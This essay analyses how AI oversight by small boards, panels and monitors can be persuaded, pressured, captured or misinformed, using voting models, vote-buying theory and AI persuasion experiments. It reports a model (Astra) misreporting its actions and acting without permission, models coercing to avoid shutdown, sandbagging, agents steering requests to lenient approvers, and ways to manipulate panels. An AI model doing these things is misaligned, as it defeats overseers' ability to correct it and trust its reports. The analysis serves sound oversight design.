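# Oversight That Depends on a Few Persuadable People: Boards, Review Panels and Monitors

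## What it means for oversight to rest on a few people

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means giving people authority over what an AI system does and what its developer does with it. Often only a few people hold that authority, such as company directors, trustees, safety reviewers, outside evaluators, or the employee who clicks "approve" before a system can act. Having so few people keeps decisions quick and makes it clear who is responsible, but it also means that anyone who wants a particular decision has only a few people to persuade.

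An overseer is a person or body with the authority to approve, refuse or stop something that another party wants to do. A panel is a group of overseers who decide together under a fixed rule, such as majority or unanimity. A monitor watches a system's work as it happens and can object or intervene.

In September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not (CNA, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*, 2026). Researchers had raised the safety concerns during internal testing, according to Zeff's Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went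 ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

The researchers who ran the tests could not have stopped the release; they could only report what they found. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that might cause severe harm, test results go to a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate, but it cannot delay the decision. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

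Astra's faults were not quite the biological, cyber and self-improvement dangers that the framework tracks, so the actual decision may have followed a less formal process. The chain may also change. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the document. The document is still a usable public guide to who holds which power.

### Finding the decisive group

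The decisive group is the smallest set of overseers whose agreement settles the outcome. Counting it separately for approval and refusal is useful because the two numbers can be very different.

In a panel of *n* members that needs *q* votes to approve a system, any *q* members can approve it and any *n* − *q* + 1 can block it, so the two numbers always add up to *n* + 1. With a single gatekeeper, both numbers are one. Each extra vote required for approval adds one to the number of people needed to approve a bad system and subtracts one from the number needed to block a good one.

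In a chain of approvals where every stage has a veto, someone seeking approval must persuade the decisive group at each stage, so the number of people to persuade adds up across stages. But someone seeking a rejection needs to persuade only the decisive group at one stage, and can choose whichever is easiest to persuade.

| Arrangement | Smallest group that can approve | Smallest group that can refuse |
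|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | 1 | 1 |
| Panel of five, majority | 3 | 3 |
| Panel of five, unanimity | 5 | 1 |
| Chain: one reviewer, then a five-member majority panel, then one executive, each with a veto | 5 | 1 |
| The same chain, but the reviewer and the panel only advise | 1 | 1 |

The last two arrangements each involve seven people and might look identical on an organisation chart. But someone arguing for release has to convince five people in one and only the executive in the other.

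OpenAI's chain looks more like the bottom row, with a board on top. The board can reverse a decision to release, but the release goes ahead if the board does nothing. An advocate of release therefore needs to persuade only the chief executive, as long as the directors don't intervene. Even the advisory group's recommendation can depend on one person, since its chair makes any final decisions the group needs.

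The number of people matters here, not the number of seats, because someone who sits at two stages of an approval chain may need to be persuaded only once to give both approvals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an original member of the board's safety committee, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He had left the committee by September 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

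### How influence reaches an overseer

Persuasion, whether honest or misleading, means changing what an overseer believes or values by argument, information or appeal. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, on conditions that include saying so publicly. An executive who tells the advisory group that a rival has just done this is persuading it, and may well be right. An AI model could also persuade a reviewer, for example by drafting a summary of its own failed safety tests that blames the testing software. That explanation might also be right, which makes the reviewer's job hard.

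Pressure changes what an overseer does by changing the personal consequences, through threats, rewards, job security or public outcry, without changing what the overseer believes. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. After a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back four days later and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out, as Stokel-Walker (2026) retells it in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. People still dispute what happened in that boardroom, but the outcome could have come about without any director coming to think better of Altman. AI systems have also applied pressure, so far in simulations. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, cite stress tests in which leading models used coercion to avoid shutdown or replacement. They add that such tests do not show how common the behaviour is in real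 use.

Capture is a lasting state in which an overseer serves the interests of the party it oversees. Prolonged persuasion or pressure can lead to it, and so can friendship or money. Many directors of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI also sit on the board of the commercial company, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The remark describes a temptation and is not evidence that anyone has given in to it. An AI system can bring about something close to capture without any scheme. A programmer who has approved a coding agent's changes for six months without mishap reads a little less of each new one, until the review is a formality that keeps the agent's work moving. Kasneci and Kasneci describe this drift as review becoming confirmation rather than scrutiny.

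Two less visible ways to influence oversight take effect before any argument starts. One is to choose the overseers, since a reviewer who already agrees doesn't need persuading. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the advisory group and its chair for one-year terms, and can reappoint them. Anthropic's founders helped to pick the first trustees of the trust that appoints most of the company's directors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a university programme on AI law, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or could raise doubts about the trustees' independence. An AI agent could do something similar without understanding office politics. If it has several human approvers on call and is rewarded for finishing tasks, it may come to send its riskier requests to whoever approves most often.

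The other quiet way to influence overseers is to control what they are told. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* has company leadership brief the board's safety committee on the evaluations for major releases, so the committee learns about a model largely from the people whose decision it reviews. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, its stated complaint was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. AI models can mislead overseers too, as Astra did when it misreported its own actions. A more serious form is what OpenAI calls "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in safety tests than it would under real conditions, enough to make the tests invalid. Even a diligent, brave and incorruptible overseer could then approve a model that should have been rejected.

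### Why an immovable overseer is no use

A good overseer can be persuaded. A reviewer who refuses everything blocks proposals without judging them, and one who approves everything provides no oversight. Oversight worked in the case of Astra, which stayed unreleased because researchers brought bad test results to the people who had been planning a launch and persuaded them not to go ahead.

An overseer's value depends on how differently they treat good and bad cases. Suppose a reviewer approves 90 of every 100 safe systems and 40 of every 100 unsafe ones. If the reviewer becomes twice as hard to convince of anything, those figures fall to 45 and 20. Unsafe approvals halve, but so does the reviewer's ability to tell the two kinds apart, because the gap between the approval rates shrinks from 50 points to 25. That loss may be worth accepting where one bad release could be a catastrophe, but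 it would be better to lower the 40 while keeping the 90. Resisting misleading influence in this sense requires skill at telling safe systems from unsafe ones, and stubbornness is a poor substitute for it.

The word "independence" also covers two different things. Formal independence is the absence of listed ties, such as employment or shareholding, between overseer and overseen, and a lawyer can check it from documents. Altman's departure from the safety committee increased the committee's formal independence. So does the position of its present chair, Zico Kolter, who sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. Independence in practice is the ability and willingness to reach and act on a judgment that the overseen party dislikes, which cannot be established from documents. OpenAI's own researchers objected to Astra despite having no formal independence. The directors of 2023 had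 full legal authority to dismiss a chief executive and did so, but the dismissal was undone within a week.

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where formal review exists, but the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive. They propose measuring reviewing power directly, for example by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, or by checking whether an objection ever changed an outcome. They point out that a high approval rate proves little, because it could reflect either an excellent model or a ceremonial review.

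### The 2002 role-play

People worried that an AI could persuade its overseers before any AI system was able to do so. In the early 2000s, some people who thought about advanced AI proposed keeping it in sealed hardware, with one text channel to its programmers, "until we were convinced it was safe". Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied that a mind much smarter than a human would simply convince them. The sceptics answered that they could always say no.

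So Yudkowsky turned the dispute into a game. One person plays the AI and another the gatekeeper, in a private chat of at least two hours. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) lists two games, against Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, with Yudkowsky playing the AI in both. He would owe Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in. The rules, which Yudkowsky wrote down afterwards, allow persuasion but not real-world pressure. The AI player may lie freely but may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including simply refusing to be convinced, as long as the conversation continues. Neither side may reveal anything except the result.

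Yudkowsky won his first two games. He played three more and lost two of them, according to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, another player later reported two wins and asked $300 for any further game, plus $450 for a win.

These few unpublished trials undermine one strong claim, that no one who had resolved to refuse could be talked out of it through a text terminal. A single counterexample is enough to refute it, if one believes the players. Some readers did not, and *Shut up and do the impossible*, a later post by Yudkowsky, quotes one who suspected that the tests were faked. The games are nearly worthless as a measure of how often people give way. Three wins in five is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Even that range assumes a random sample of gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's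 stated policy was to play only people who advocated sealing an AI in and could not imagine being talked round.

The secrecy weakens the evidence more than the small numbers do. Yudkowsky defended it on the ground that people who read a transcript would tell themselves they would never have fallen for that, and he may be right. But without transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers yielded to an argument, to exhaustion, or to the thought that a win for the AI would make a useful point in public. They also can't train gatekeepers to resist a method they haven't seen. The experiments could understate the risk from a real system, because a human player is weaker than the AI in the story, or overstate it, because a gatekeeper who gives in loses little. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

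The games are designed to test exactly one gatekeeper, so they provide no evidence about panels. Under the rules, the gatekeeper may not consult friends during play or make the AI address an imaginary committee. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI must convince all or most of a real committee, but left it for others to try.

### Size, rotation and independence

A larger panel is the obvious remedy, because someone then has to win over more people. Rotation replaces or reassigns overseers on a schedule so that none stays long with the same party, and is meant to prevent capture. Making overseers independent of the party under review is meant to protect them from pressure and to prevent hand-picking.

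Control of information is harder to address. Nine directors who read the same slanted briefing will tend to make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Their effective number of votes, meaning the number of fully independent judges who would provide the same combined information, may then be closer to two than to nine.

Little of the evidence on these remedies comes from decisions like the one about Astra. Some comes from mathematical models of voting and influence. Some comes from experiments in which AI systems try to change people's minds or people check AI work, and from tests of panels that evaluate AI. The longest records come from juries, auditors and corporate boards, where the party trying to get its way has always been human.

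## What models of voting and influence predict about panels

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet gave the first formal argument for trusting a larger group over a smaller one. His theorem applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out two assumptions. Each member must be right more often than not, and, whichever answer is right, one member's mistake must not make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, a larger panel (of odd size, to avoid ties) is right more often than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches certainty as members are added. If each member is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time on a panel of three and 90 per cent of the time on a panel of nine.

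Condorcet's voters were merely fallible, and nobody was working on them. The same arithmetic still applies when somebody is.

### Counting the people won over

Suppose an advocate wants approval for a system that deserves refusal, and wins over each member of an *n*-person panel with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The advocate gets a majority by winning over at least (*n* + 1)/2 members, so the probability of a bad approval is the sum of

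C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 up to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. With three members and *p* = 0.3, exactly two give way with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, and all three with probability 0.027, which makes 0.216.

| Panel size | Risk of a bad approval if *p* = 0.3 | Risk if *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
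| 3 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

The risk falls in one column and rises in the other because adding two members to a panel can either rescue a decision or spoil it, and *p* determines which is more likely. The newcomers change the result only if the existing members split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. They rescue the decision if a bare majority had given way and both newcomers hold firm, and they spoil it if a bare majority had held firm and both give way. Comparing the two terms in the sum gives a ratio of rescues to spoilings of (1 − *p*) to *p*. Rescues therefore outnumber spoilings by seven to three when *p* is 0.3, and spoilings outnumber rescues by six to four when *p* is 0.6.

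Enlarging a panel that decides by majority vote strengthens whatever tendency its members already have. Against an advocate who persuades most listeners, the safest such panel has one member. When each member is more likely to resist, a larger panel is safer, but the benefit is limited. Nine members who each have a 0.3 chance of being persuaded are about as hard to win over as one member with a 0.1 chance, so a company that could train one reviewer to that standard would get about the same protection without paying eight more people.

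### When everyone reads the same briefing

Independence is the assumption that real panels are most likely to violate. Suppose the members all read one briefing, which has a 0.2 probability of misleading them all into approving a bad system. Otherwise, the advocate has to persuade each member separately, with a 0.3 probability of success each time. A single overseer then approves the bad system with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. The probability is 0.33 for a panel of five and 0.28 for a panel of nine. Adding more members can't reduce it below 0.20, because a misleading briefing would sway them too.

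Improving the briefing reduces the risk more than adding members does. If a second, separately written account of the evidence cut the chance of a collective mistake from 0.2 to 0.1, the five-member panel's risk would fall to 0.25, lower than if four more people joined and read the original briefing.

Members can also lose their independence without any shared document, because some arguments are better than others. If half of an advocate's arguments convince nobody and the other half convince each listener with probability 0.6, each member gives way 30 per cent of the time overall, as in the first column of the table. But a panel of nine gives way to 73 per cent of the better arguments, and so to 37 per cent of all of them, which is worse than one person acting alone. Someone who measured a rate of 0.3 in individual reviewers and put it into Condorcet's formula would have expected 10 per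 cent.

That example bears on a complaint about the whole family of jury theorems. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) finds "a fundamental tension" between the voters' independence and their competence. The nine reviewers are independent again if we look only at cases with the strong kind of argument. But in those cases each of them is wrong more often than right, so the theorem implies that a larger panel would be more likely to reach the wrong answer. If we average over all the cases, the reviewers are competent again, but their votes are no longer independent.

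### The effective number of votes

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples whose members resemble each other, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to panels of AI models that judge other models' answers. Score each member 1 for a mistake on a case and 0 otherwise. Let every member's score have variance *v*, and let *r* be the average correlation between the scores of two members. The variance of the panel's average score then has *n* terms of size *v* and *n*(*n* − 1) terms that average *rv*, all divided by *n*², which comes to

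(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For *m* fully independent judges the variance would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Nine judges count as nine effective votes if *r* is zero, five if *r* is 0.1, and about two if *r* is 0.4, which is close to the average that Kohli measured among nine AI judges. As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/*r*, so a panel of any size has at most ten effective votes at a correlation of 0.1 and two and a half at 0.4. Kohli notes that the formula assumes roughly equal correlations between all pairs. A single average would therefore not be enough to assess a panel of seven close colleagues and two outsiders.

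The effective number describes how noisy the panel's average is. It doesn't give the number of people an advocate has to persuade or the chance of losing a majority. In the briefing example, the correlation between two members' giving way is 0.32, so the nine members have an effective number of about two and a half. Yet three independent members who each gave way with probability 0.44 would approve the bad system 41 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the nine who share a briefing.

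Researchers usually measure *r* on ordinary test cases, where nobody is trying to get a particular answer. Two reviewers might make quite different mistakes on such cases and still both be persuaded by a well-liked colleague. An advocate will also look for the arguments and cases on which the members' weaknesses coincide. A low correlation on a random sample is therefore good evidence that members won't make the same careless mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they won't all be manipulated.

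### Majority, unanimity and the rules between

Requiring every member to approve makes it much harder to get a bad system through. If each of five independent members has a 0.3 chance of giving way, all five do so only about once in 400 attempts. But the rule also causes more good systems to be rejected. The table below compares the reviewer from the previous section, in the first row, with a panel of five such reviewers who judge independently.

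| Rule for approval | Safe systems approved, of 100 | Unsafe systems approved, of 100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Three of five | 99 | 32 | 67 |
| Four of five | 92 | 9 | 83 |
| Five of five | 59 | 1 | 58 |

Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates unsafe approvals but blocks 41 of every 100 safe systems. Requiring four of five votes best separates safe systems from unsafe ones here, though another rule might be best with different reviewers. If one unsafe release could be a catastrophe, unanimity may still be the right choice.

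Someone may also want the panel to refuse. A competitor might lobby against a safe product, or a developer's own staff might want to block a safeguard that needs the panel's consent. Suppose all five members of a panel would otherwise approve a proposal, and such a person can persuade each of them to refuse with probability 0.3. The proposal then fails 16 per cent of the time under majority rule, 47 per cent when it needs four votes, and 83 per cent under unanimity.

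No voting rule reduces the risk from the shared briefing. If the briefing has a 0.20 probability of swaying all five members at once, the risk of approval stays at 0.20 even if the vote must be unanimous.

### Offers that depend on other people's votes

An advocate with money or jobs to offer, and not just arguments, can make each member's offer depend on how the other members vote. The binomial sum leaves this out. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently from other votes can control a committee's decision at no cost.

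Dal Bó (2004), the working version of the paper, explains this with an example in which three neighbours own a green space together. A developer wants to buy it for a very low price and cover it with houses, which would leave each neighbour worse off by, say, £50,000. The sale needs two of the three votes. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus £50,000 if that vote is decisive.

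Each of the three does better by voting yes, whatever the other two do. If the other two vote the same way, a third vote can't change the outcome, and a yes vote earns a penny. If they split, a yes vote brings about the sale, but the developer then covers the whole loss and adds the penny. So all three vote yes. Because no single vote was decisive, the developer pays only threepence in bribes to get the land, whereas a sole owner would have wanted £50,000.

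The scheme works on a committee of any size and under any voting rule except unanimity. Under unanimity every yes vote is decisive, so the developer owes each neighbour the full £50,000. Promising each other beforehand to vote no doesn't help the neighbours, since each still does better by breaking the promise.

This works only if the developer can see how each person voted. With secret ballots, the developer can pay only according to the result and must compensate two of the three neighbours in full, which costs £100,000. On a larger committee, the developer must cover the full loss of a bare majority. The cost is the same with open ballots if the developer can make only simple offers of the form "so much for a yes".

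Members must also care only about the outcome and not about how they themselves voted, but they often do care about their votes, because of conscience or because someone will hold the vote against them. A secret ballot hides members from their critics as well as from their corrupters, which complicates the case for secrecy. Let *d* be each of three members' loss from a bad decision, and let *c* be a member's loss when the appointing body sees a bad vote and declines to reappoint them. With open ballots, the outsider pays the smaller of 3*c* and 2(*c* + *d*). With secret ballots, Dal Bó assumes that the appointing body replaces the whole panel after a bad approval, and the price is 2(*c* + *d*). If *d* is £50,000 and *c* is £5,000, buying the panel costs £15,000 with open ballots and £110,000 with secret ones. Once *c* is more than twice *d*, secrecy no longer raises the price, and open voting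 is better because it shows which members to remove.

Dal Bó therefore recommends secret ballots unless observers can impose a strong penalty and recognize a bad vote. The second condition is harder to meet for a safety panel inside an AI company. If the observers are colleagues who want a launch, they may reward bad votes and punish good ones, and open ballots would make the panel even easier to influence.

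The neighbours could also defend themselves with a binding contract, such as one that fines anyone who votes yes and shares out the money, but Dal Bó's basic result assumes that they can't write one. A milder defence is to let the members decide by secret ballot, before the main vote, whether to require unanimity. If all of them must agree to the change, the outsider need only compensate one person to prevent it. If any one member can make the change, the outsider must compensate everyone, but every member then has a veto, with the drawbacks shown in the table above.

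Finally, the members have to believe the developer's promise of £50,000, which the developer expects never to pay. In the original version of the paper, Dal Bó (2000) adds that the outsider may spend less on bribes if the committee overestimates how much money the outsider has. A member who thinks the result is already settled will also sell a vote for less. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* points to testimony about the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who bribed jurors, and suggests that he tried to convince them that he had already bought the jury.

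Nothing here shows that anyone has bought an AI safety panel this way, and a written contract of this kind would be strong evidence for a prosecutor. But a threat can work the same way. Suppose a chief executive lets it be known that anyone who casts the deciding vote against a launch will have to answer for it, but that nobody will be asked about their vote if the result is lopsided. If the members take this seriously, they all approve the launch, and the executive never has to carry out the threat.

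### Choosing who reads the evidence, and what it tests

An advocate who can offer only information can still choose who receives it. Caillaud and Tirole (2007), in *Consensus Building*, asked how a project's sponsor should persuade a group when studying the evidence takes effort. In their model, each member will either gain or lose from the project but doesn't know which. A member can find out by reading a report from the sponsor, or can vote without reading it.

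Suppose a gain or a loss is worth 1 and the effort of reading is equivalent to a loss of 0.1. A member then approves without reading if the chance of gaining is at least 0.5, and is willing to read if the chance is between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose Ann's chance of gaining is 0.4, Ben's is 0.3, both must approve, and any project that is good for Ben is also good for Ann. Neither will approve without more information. The sponsor gives the report to Ann alone. If she finds that she gains, Ben's chance rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, and he approves without reading it. The project therefore passes with probability 0.4. If Ben were the only decision-maker, he would read the report himself and approve with probability 0.3, so giving Ann a veto as well makes it easier for the sponsor to win approval.

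Caillaud and Tirole call this a "persuasion cascade". It depends on members tending to gain from the same projects. If Ann's and Ben's gains were independent, both would have to read the report, and the project would pass with probability 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. The cascade also can't begin with an enthusiast. If Ann's chance of gaining were 0.95, she would approve without reading, and Ben, knowing this, would learn nothing from her support. So the sponsor looks for the most favourable member who will still read the report and whose approval will persuade the others. This member is usually not the most hostile and need not cast the deciding vote.

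The sponsor can do better still by keeping members unsure who has read the report. If Ann and Ben each have a 0.4 chance of gaining from the project, and learning that one of them gains raises the other's chance to 0.8, approaching one of them openly gets the project approved with probability 0.4. Suppose the sponsor instead secretly approaches Ann 31 per cent of the time, Ben 31 per cent of the time, and nobody the rest of the time. A member who hasn't received the report thinks the other may well have read it, and so approves. The probability of approval rises to about 0.62, although in more than a third of cases neither member has read the report. Caillaud and Tirole point out that this strategy fails if members simply tell each other before the vote whether anyone asked them to read the report, which prevents them from "foolishly engaging in collective rubberstamping".

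*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) assumes that every voter sees the same evidence and understands it perfectly, without effort. The sponsor influences the vote by choosing which test to run, and can't falsify or hide the result. Even so, the sponsor in the model will design a test that lets through some bad proposals, as many as the voters will tolerate.

Suppose a five-member safety panel reviews systems of which 40 in every 100 are safe. All the members want to approve safe systems and refuse unsafe ones, but they differ in how sure of safety they need to be before approving a system: 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95 per cent. Under majority rule, the developer has to satisfy the member who needs 80 per cent. The developer's best test passes all 40 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones, so a system that passes has exactly an 80 per cent chance of being safe. Under unanimity, the developer has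 to satisfy the member who needs 95 per cent, and the best test still passes all 40 safe systems but only 2 unsafe ones.

Alonso and Câmara prove a general version. If the voters would agree once they knew the facts, and also agree on which facts make a proposal better or worse, none of them prefers any other rule to unanimity, because a stricter rule forces the sponsor to supply better evidence. This result differs from the earlier table, where unanimity blocked 41 of every 100 safe systems, because Alonso and Câmara assume that no panel member makes mistakes or gives in to someone who wants a refusal, and that the sponsor can answer a stricter rule with a better test. If a developer can run better tests, the table overstates how many safe systems unanimity would block. But better tests won't change the votes of members who refuse safe systems through confusion or for reasons of their own.

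The result is worse for members when their interests conflict. Alonso and Câmara describe three voters and three equally likely situations. In each situation, the proposal gives a different voter a gain of 1.1 and the other two a loss of 1. With no evidence, all three vote no, since each expects to lose 0.3. The sponsor then runs a test that truthfully rules out one of the situations. One voter learns that the proposal will certainly hurt them, but the other two now have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they vote yes. Which two vote yes depends on the test result, but they always form a majority and the proposal always passes. On average, all three voters are worse off than they would have been without the test. A unanimity rule prevents this, because the same test result would have to convince all three.

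Caillaud and Tirole found that an extra veto can help a sponsor, while Alonso and Câmara found that requiring everyone's consent protects the voters. Each result holds under its own assumptions. A veto adds protection when its holder examines the evidence, but may add none if they defer to someone else.

Alonso and Câmara also consider a panel that refuses everything unless the sponsor runs a fully informative test. The panel would do better this way than under any voting rule, if it could commit to the policy. But if the sponsor ran a less informative test and the result favoured approval, a majority would want to approve. A regulator or a company charter could hold the panel to its policy by fixing the required tests in advance, provided the people who chose them knew which tests mattered. All of this assumes honest results. A developer that reports only its successful runs, or a model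 that behaves differently under test, has more room to influence the panel than either paper allows for.

### Collusion, and the case for rotation

The models so far concern a single decision, but overseers who deal with the same party for years face another kind of influence. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models this influence with an owner who can't watch a worker and hires a supervisor to do it. If the supervisor earns a fixed salary and has no private dealings with the worker, the supervisor has no reason to lie, and the owner learns everything the supervisor sees.

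If the supervisor and the worker can make a side deal that the owner can't observe, they will report whatever earns the two of them the most money in total, and split the money. In Tirole's example, an engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces in a factory where the owner can't base pay on the true quality. The engineer always reports few faults, so the reports are worthless and the owner would do better not to employ an engineer.

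The conclusion is this strong because the owner cannot check the reports. If a later outcome reveals part of the truth, the owner can tie the supervisor's pay to it, which restores some of the incentive to be strict. In AI oversight, this works better for tasks whose failures soon come to light, such as writing code, than for judgments about rare disasters, where a lax reviewer may look like a good one for years.

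Side deals seldom involve cash, because cash is easy to trace. Tirole mentions workers who keep the shop floor peaceful for a lenient foreman, and defence contractors who give jobs to officials they have dealt with. Other favours are only affection and respect. No court will enforce such a bargain, so it depends largely on both sides expecting to meet again. Suppose the risk and guilt of covering up a fault outweigh any favours worth less than 5 units to a reviewer, and the grateful party returns favours worth 1 unit at each later review. The bargain is then worth making only if at least five more reviews follow, so moving the reviewer after three removes the temptation. Tirole suggests that this may be why organisations make supervisors change posts.

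The case against rotation is that supervisors also learn more through long acquaintance. Repeated observation makes it easier to tell bad work from bad luck, and people who expect to stay have more reason to learn how a particular system works. Suppose a new reviewer catches half of all serious faults and an experienced one catches 80 per cent, when honest. Replacing the experienced reviewer increases the expected number of faults caught only if the chance that they have started ignoring faults is more than three in eight. Tirole's theory doesn't establish whether the chance is that high, and the field studies of auditors discussed later are an attempt to find out.

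Tirole doubts that a long relationship between the owner and the supervisor would balance the one between the supervisor and the worker. The worker usually knows what the supervisor saw and can therefore tell whether the supervisor kept their bargain, while the owner would need a very long record to learn as much. Outside consultants' short engagements leave them almost free of side deals, but they cost more and often get less access to the facts.

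Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a bargain in which the supervisor takes a favour in return for not investigating at all. This bargain would be harder to catch by checking reports against evidence, because the supervisor never collects evidence that could contradict them.

An AI agent that keeps no memory between tasks can't honour a bargain of this sort, though the company that runs it can. If AI systems also do the reviewing, replacing one copy of a model with another doesn't provide the benefits of rotation, because whatever made the first copy lenient toward the system under review will probably work on the second. A company that wanted those benefits would have to bring in a different model and pay for the time it takes to learn the job.

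## Experiments in which AI systems persuade individuals

The voting models depend on *p*, the chance that an advocate persuades a single panel member, but they don't provide an estimate of it. No published experiment seems to have measured *p* for an AI system arguing with its own safety reviewer. The closest evidence comes from short text chats in which AI systems try to change ordinary people's minds, mostly about politics, and from a few studies of doctors.

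### AI systems against practised persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to find out whether AI can out-argue people who are good at arguing. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the researchers registered their plans before collecting any data.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader and then rated it again. Software randomly assigned participants to a human or an AI system without telling them which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. A persuader's effect is how much further participants moved than the control group. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed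 to persuade by giving information.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The random workers had little reason to try hard, since they earned £12 an hour and only the best tenth received a £10 bonus. The other groups had much more reason to. The tournament group came from 1,154 entrants. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and a typical one had already held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours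 on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI.

After losing, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could argue with the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance. The table slightly understates the change in AI's lead, because its 4.6 comes from an analysis that pools the experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated AI's effect separately for each experiment, its lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

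An overseer has to say yes or no, so the number of people who change sides is more informative than an average shift on a scale. Among participants who opposed their proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders. The 48 per cent figure is the closest these experiments come to measuring *p*, although some of those people would presumably have changed their answers anyway. It is close to one half, and if *p* is above one half, adding members makes a majority panel easier to win over.

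In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

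### Winning by volume

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To test this explanation, they limited the AI to roughly a debater's message length and speed in one version of the second experiment. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of under 2 points.

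They also counted checkable factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far participants moved. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

The total number of claims a partner made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that the partner had made things up.

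The explanation is plausible but not proven. The restriction changed both length and speed, so it is unclear which mattered. Claims and persuasion were only correlated, and longer messages contain more of everything, not just claims. However, persuasion was more closely correlated with the number of claims than with the number of words.

Limiting how much the AI could say and how quickly took only about 4 points off its persuasive effect of about 14 points, which left it as persuasive as a coached debating champion. Participants also said they learned less from the AI under this limit. Overseers could limit what an AI system tells a reviewer in the same way, but a safety reviewer may need some of the information that would be lost.

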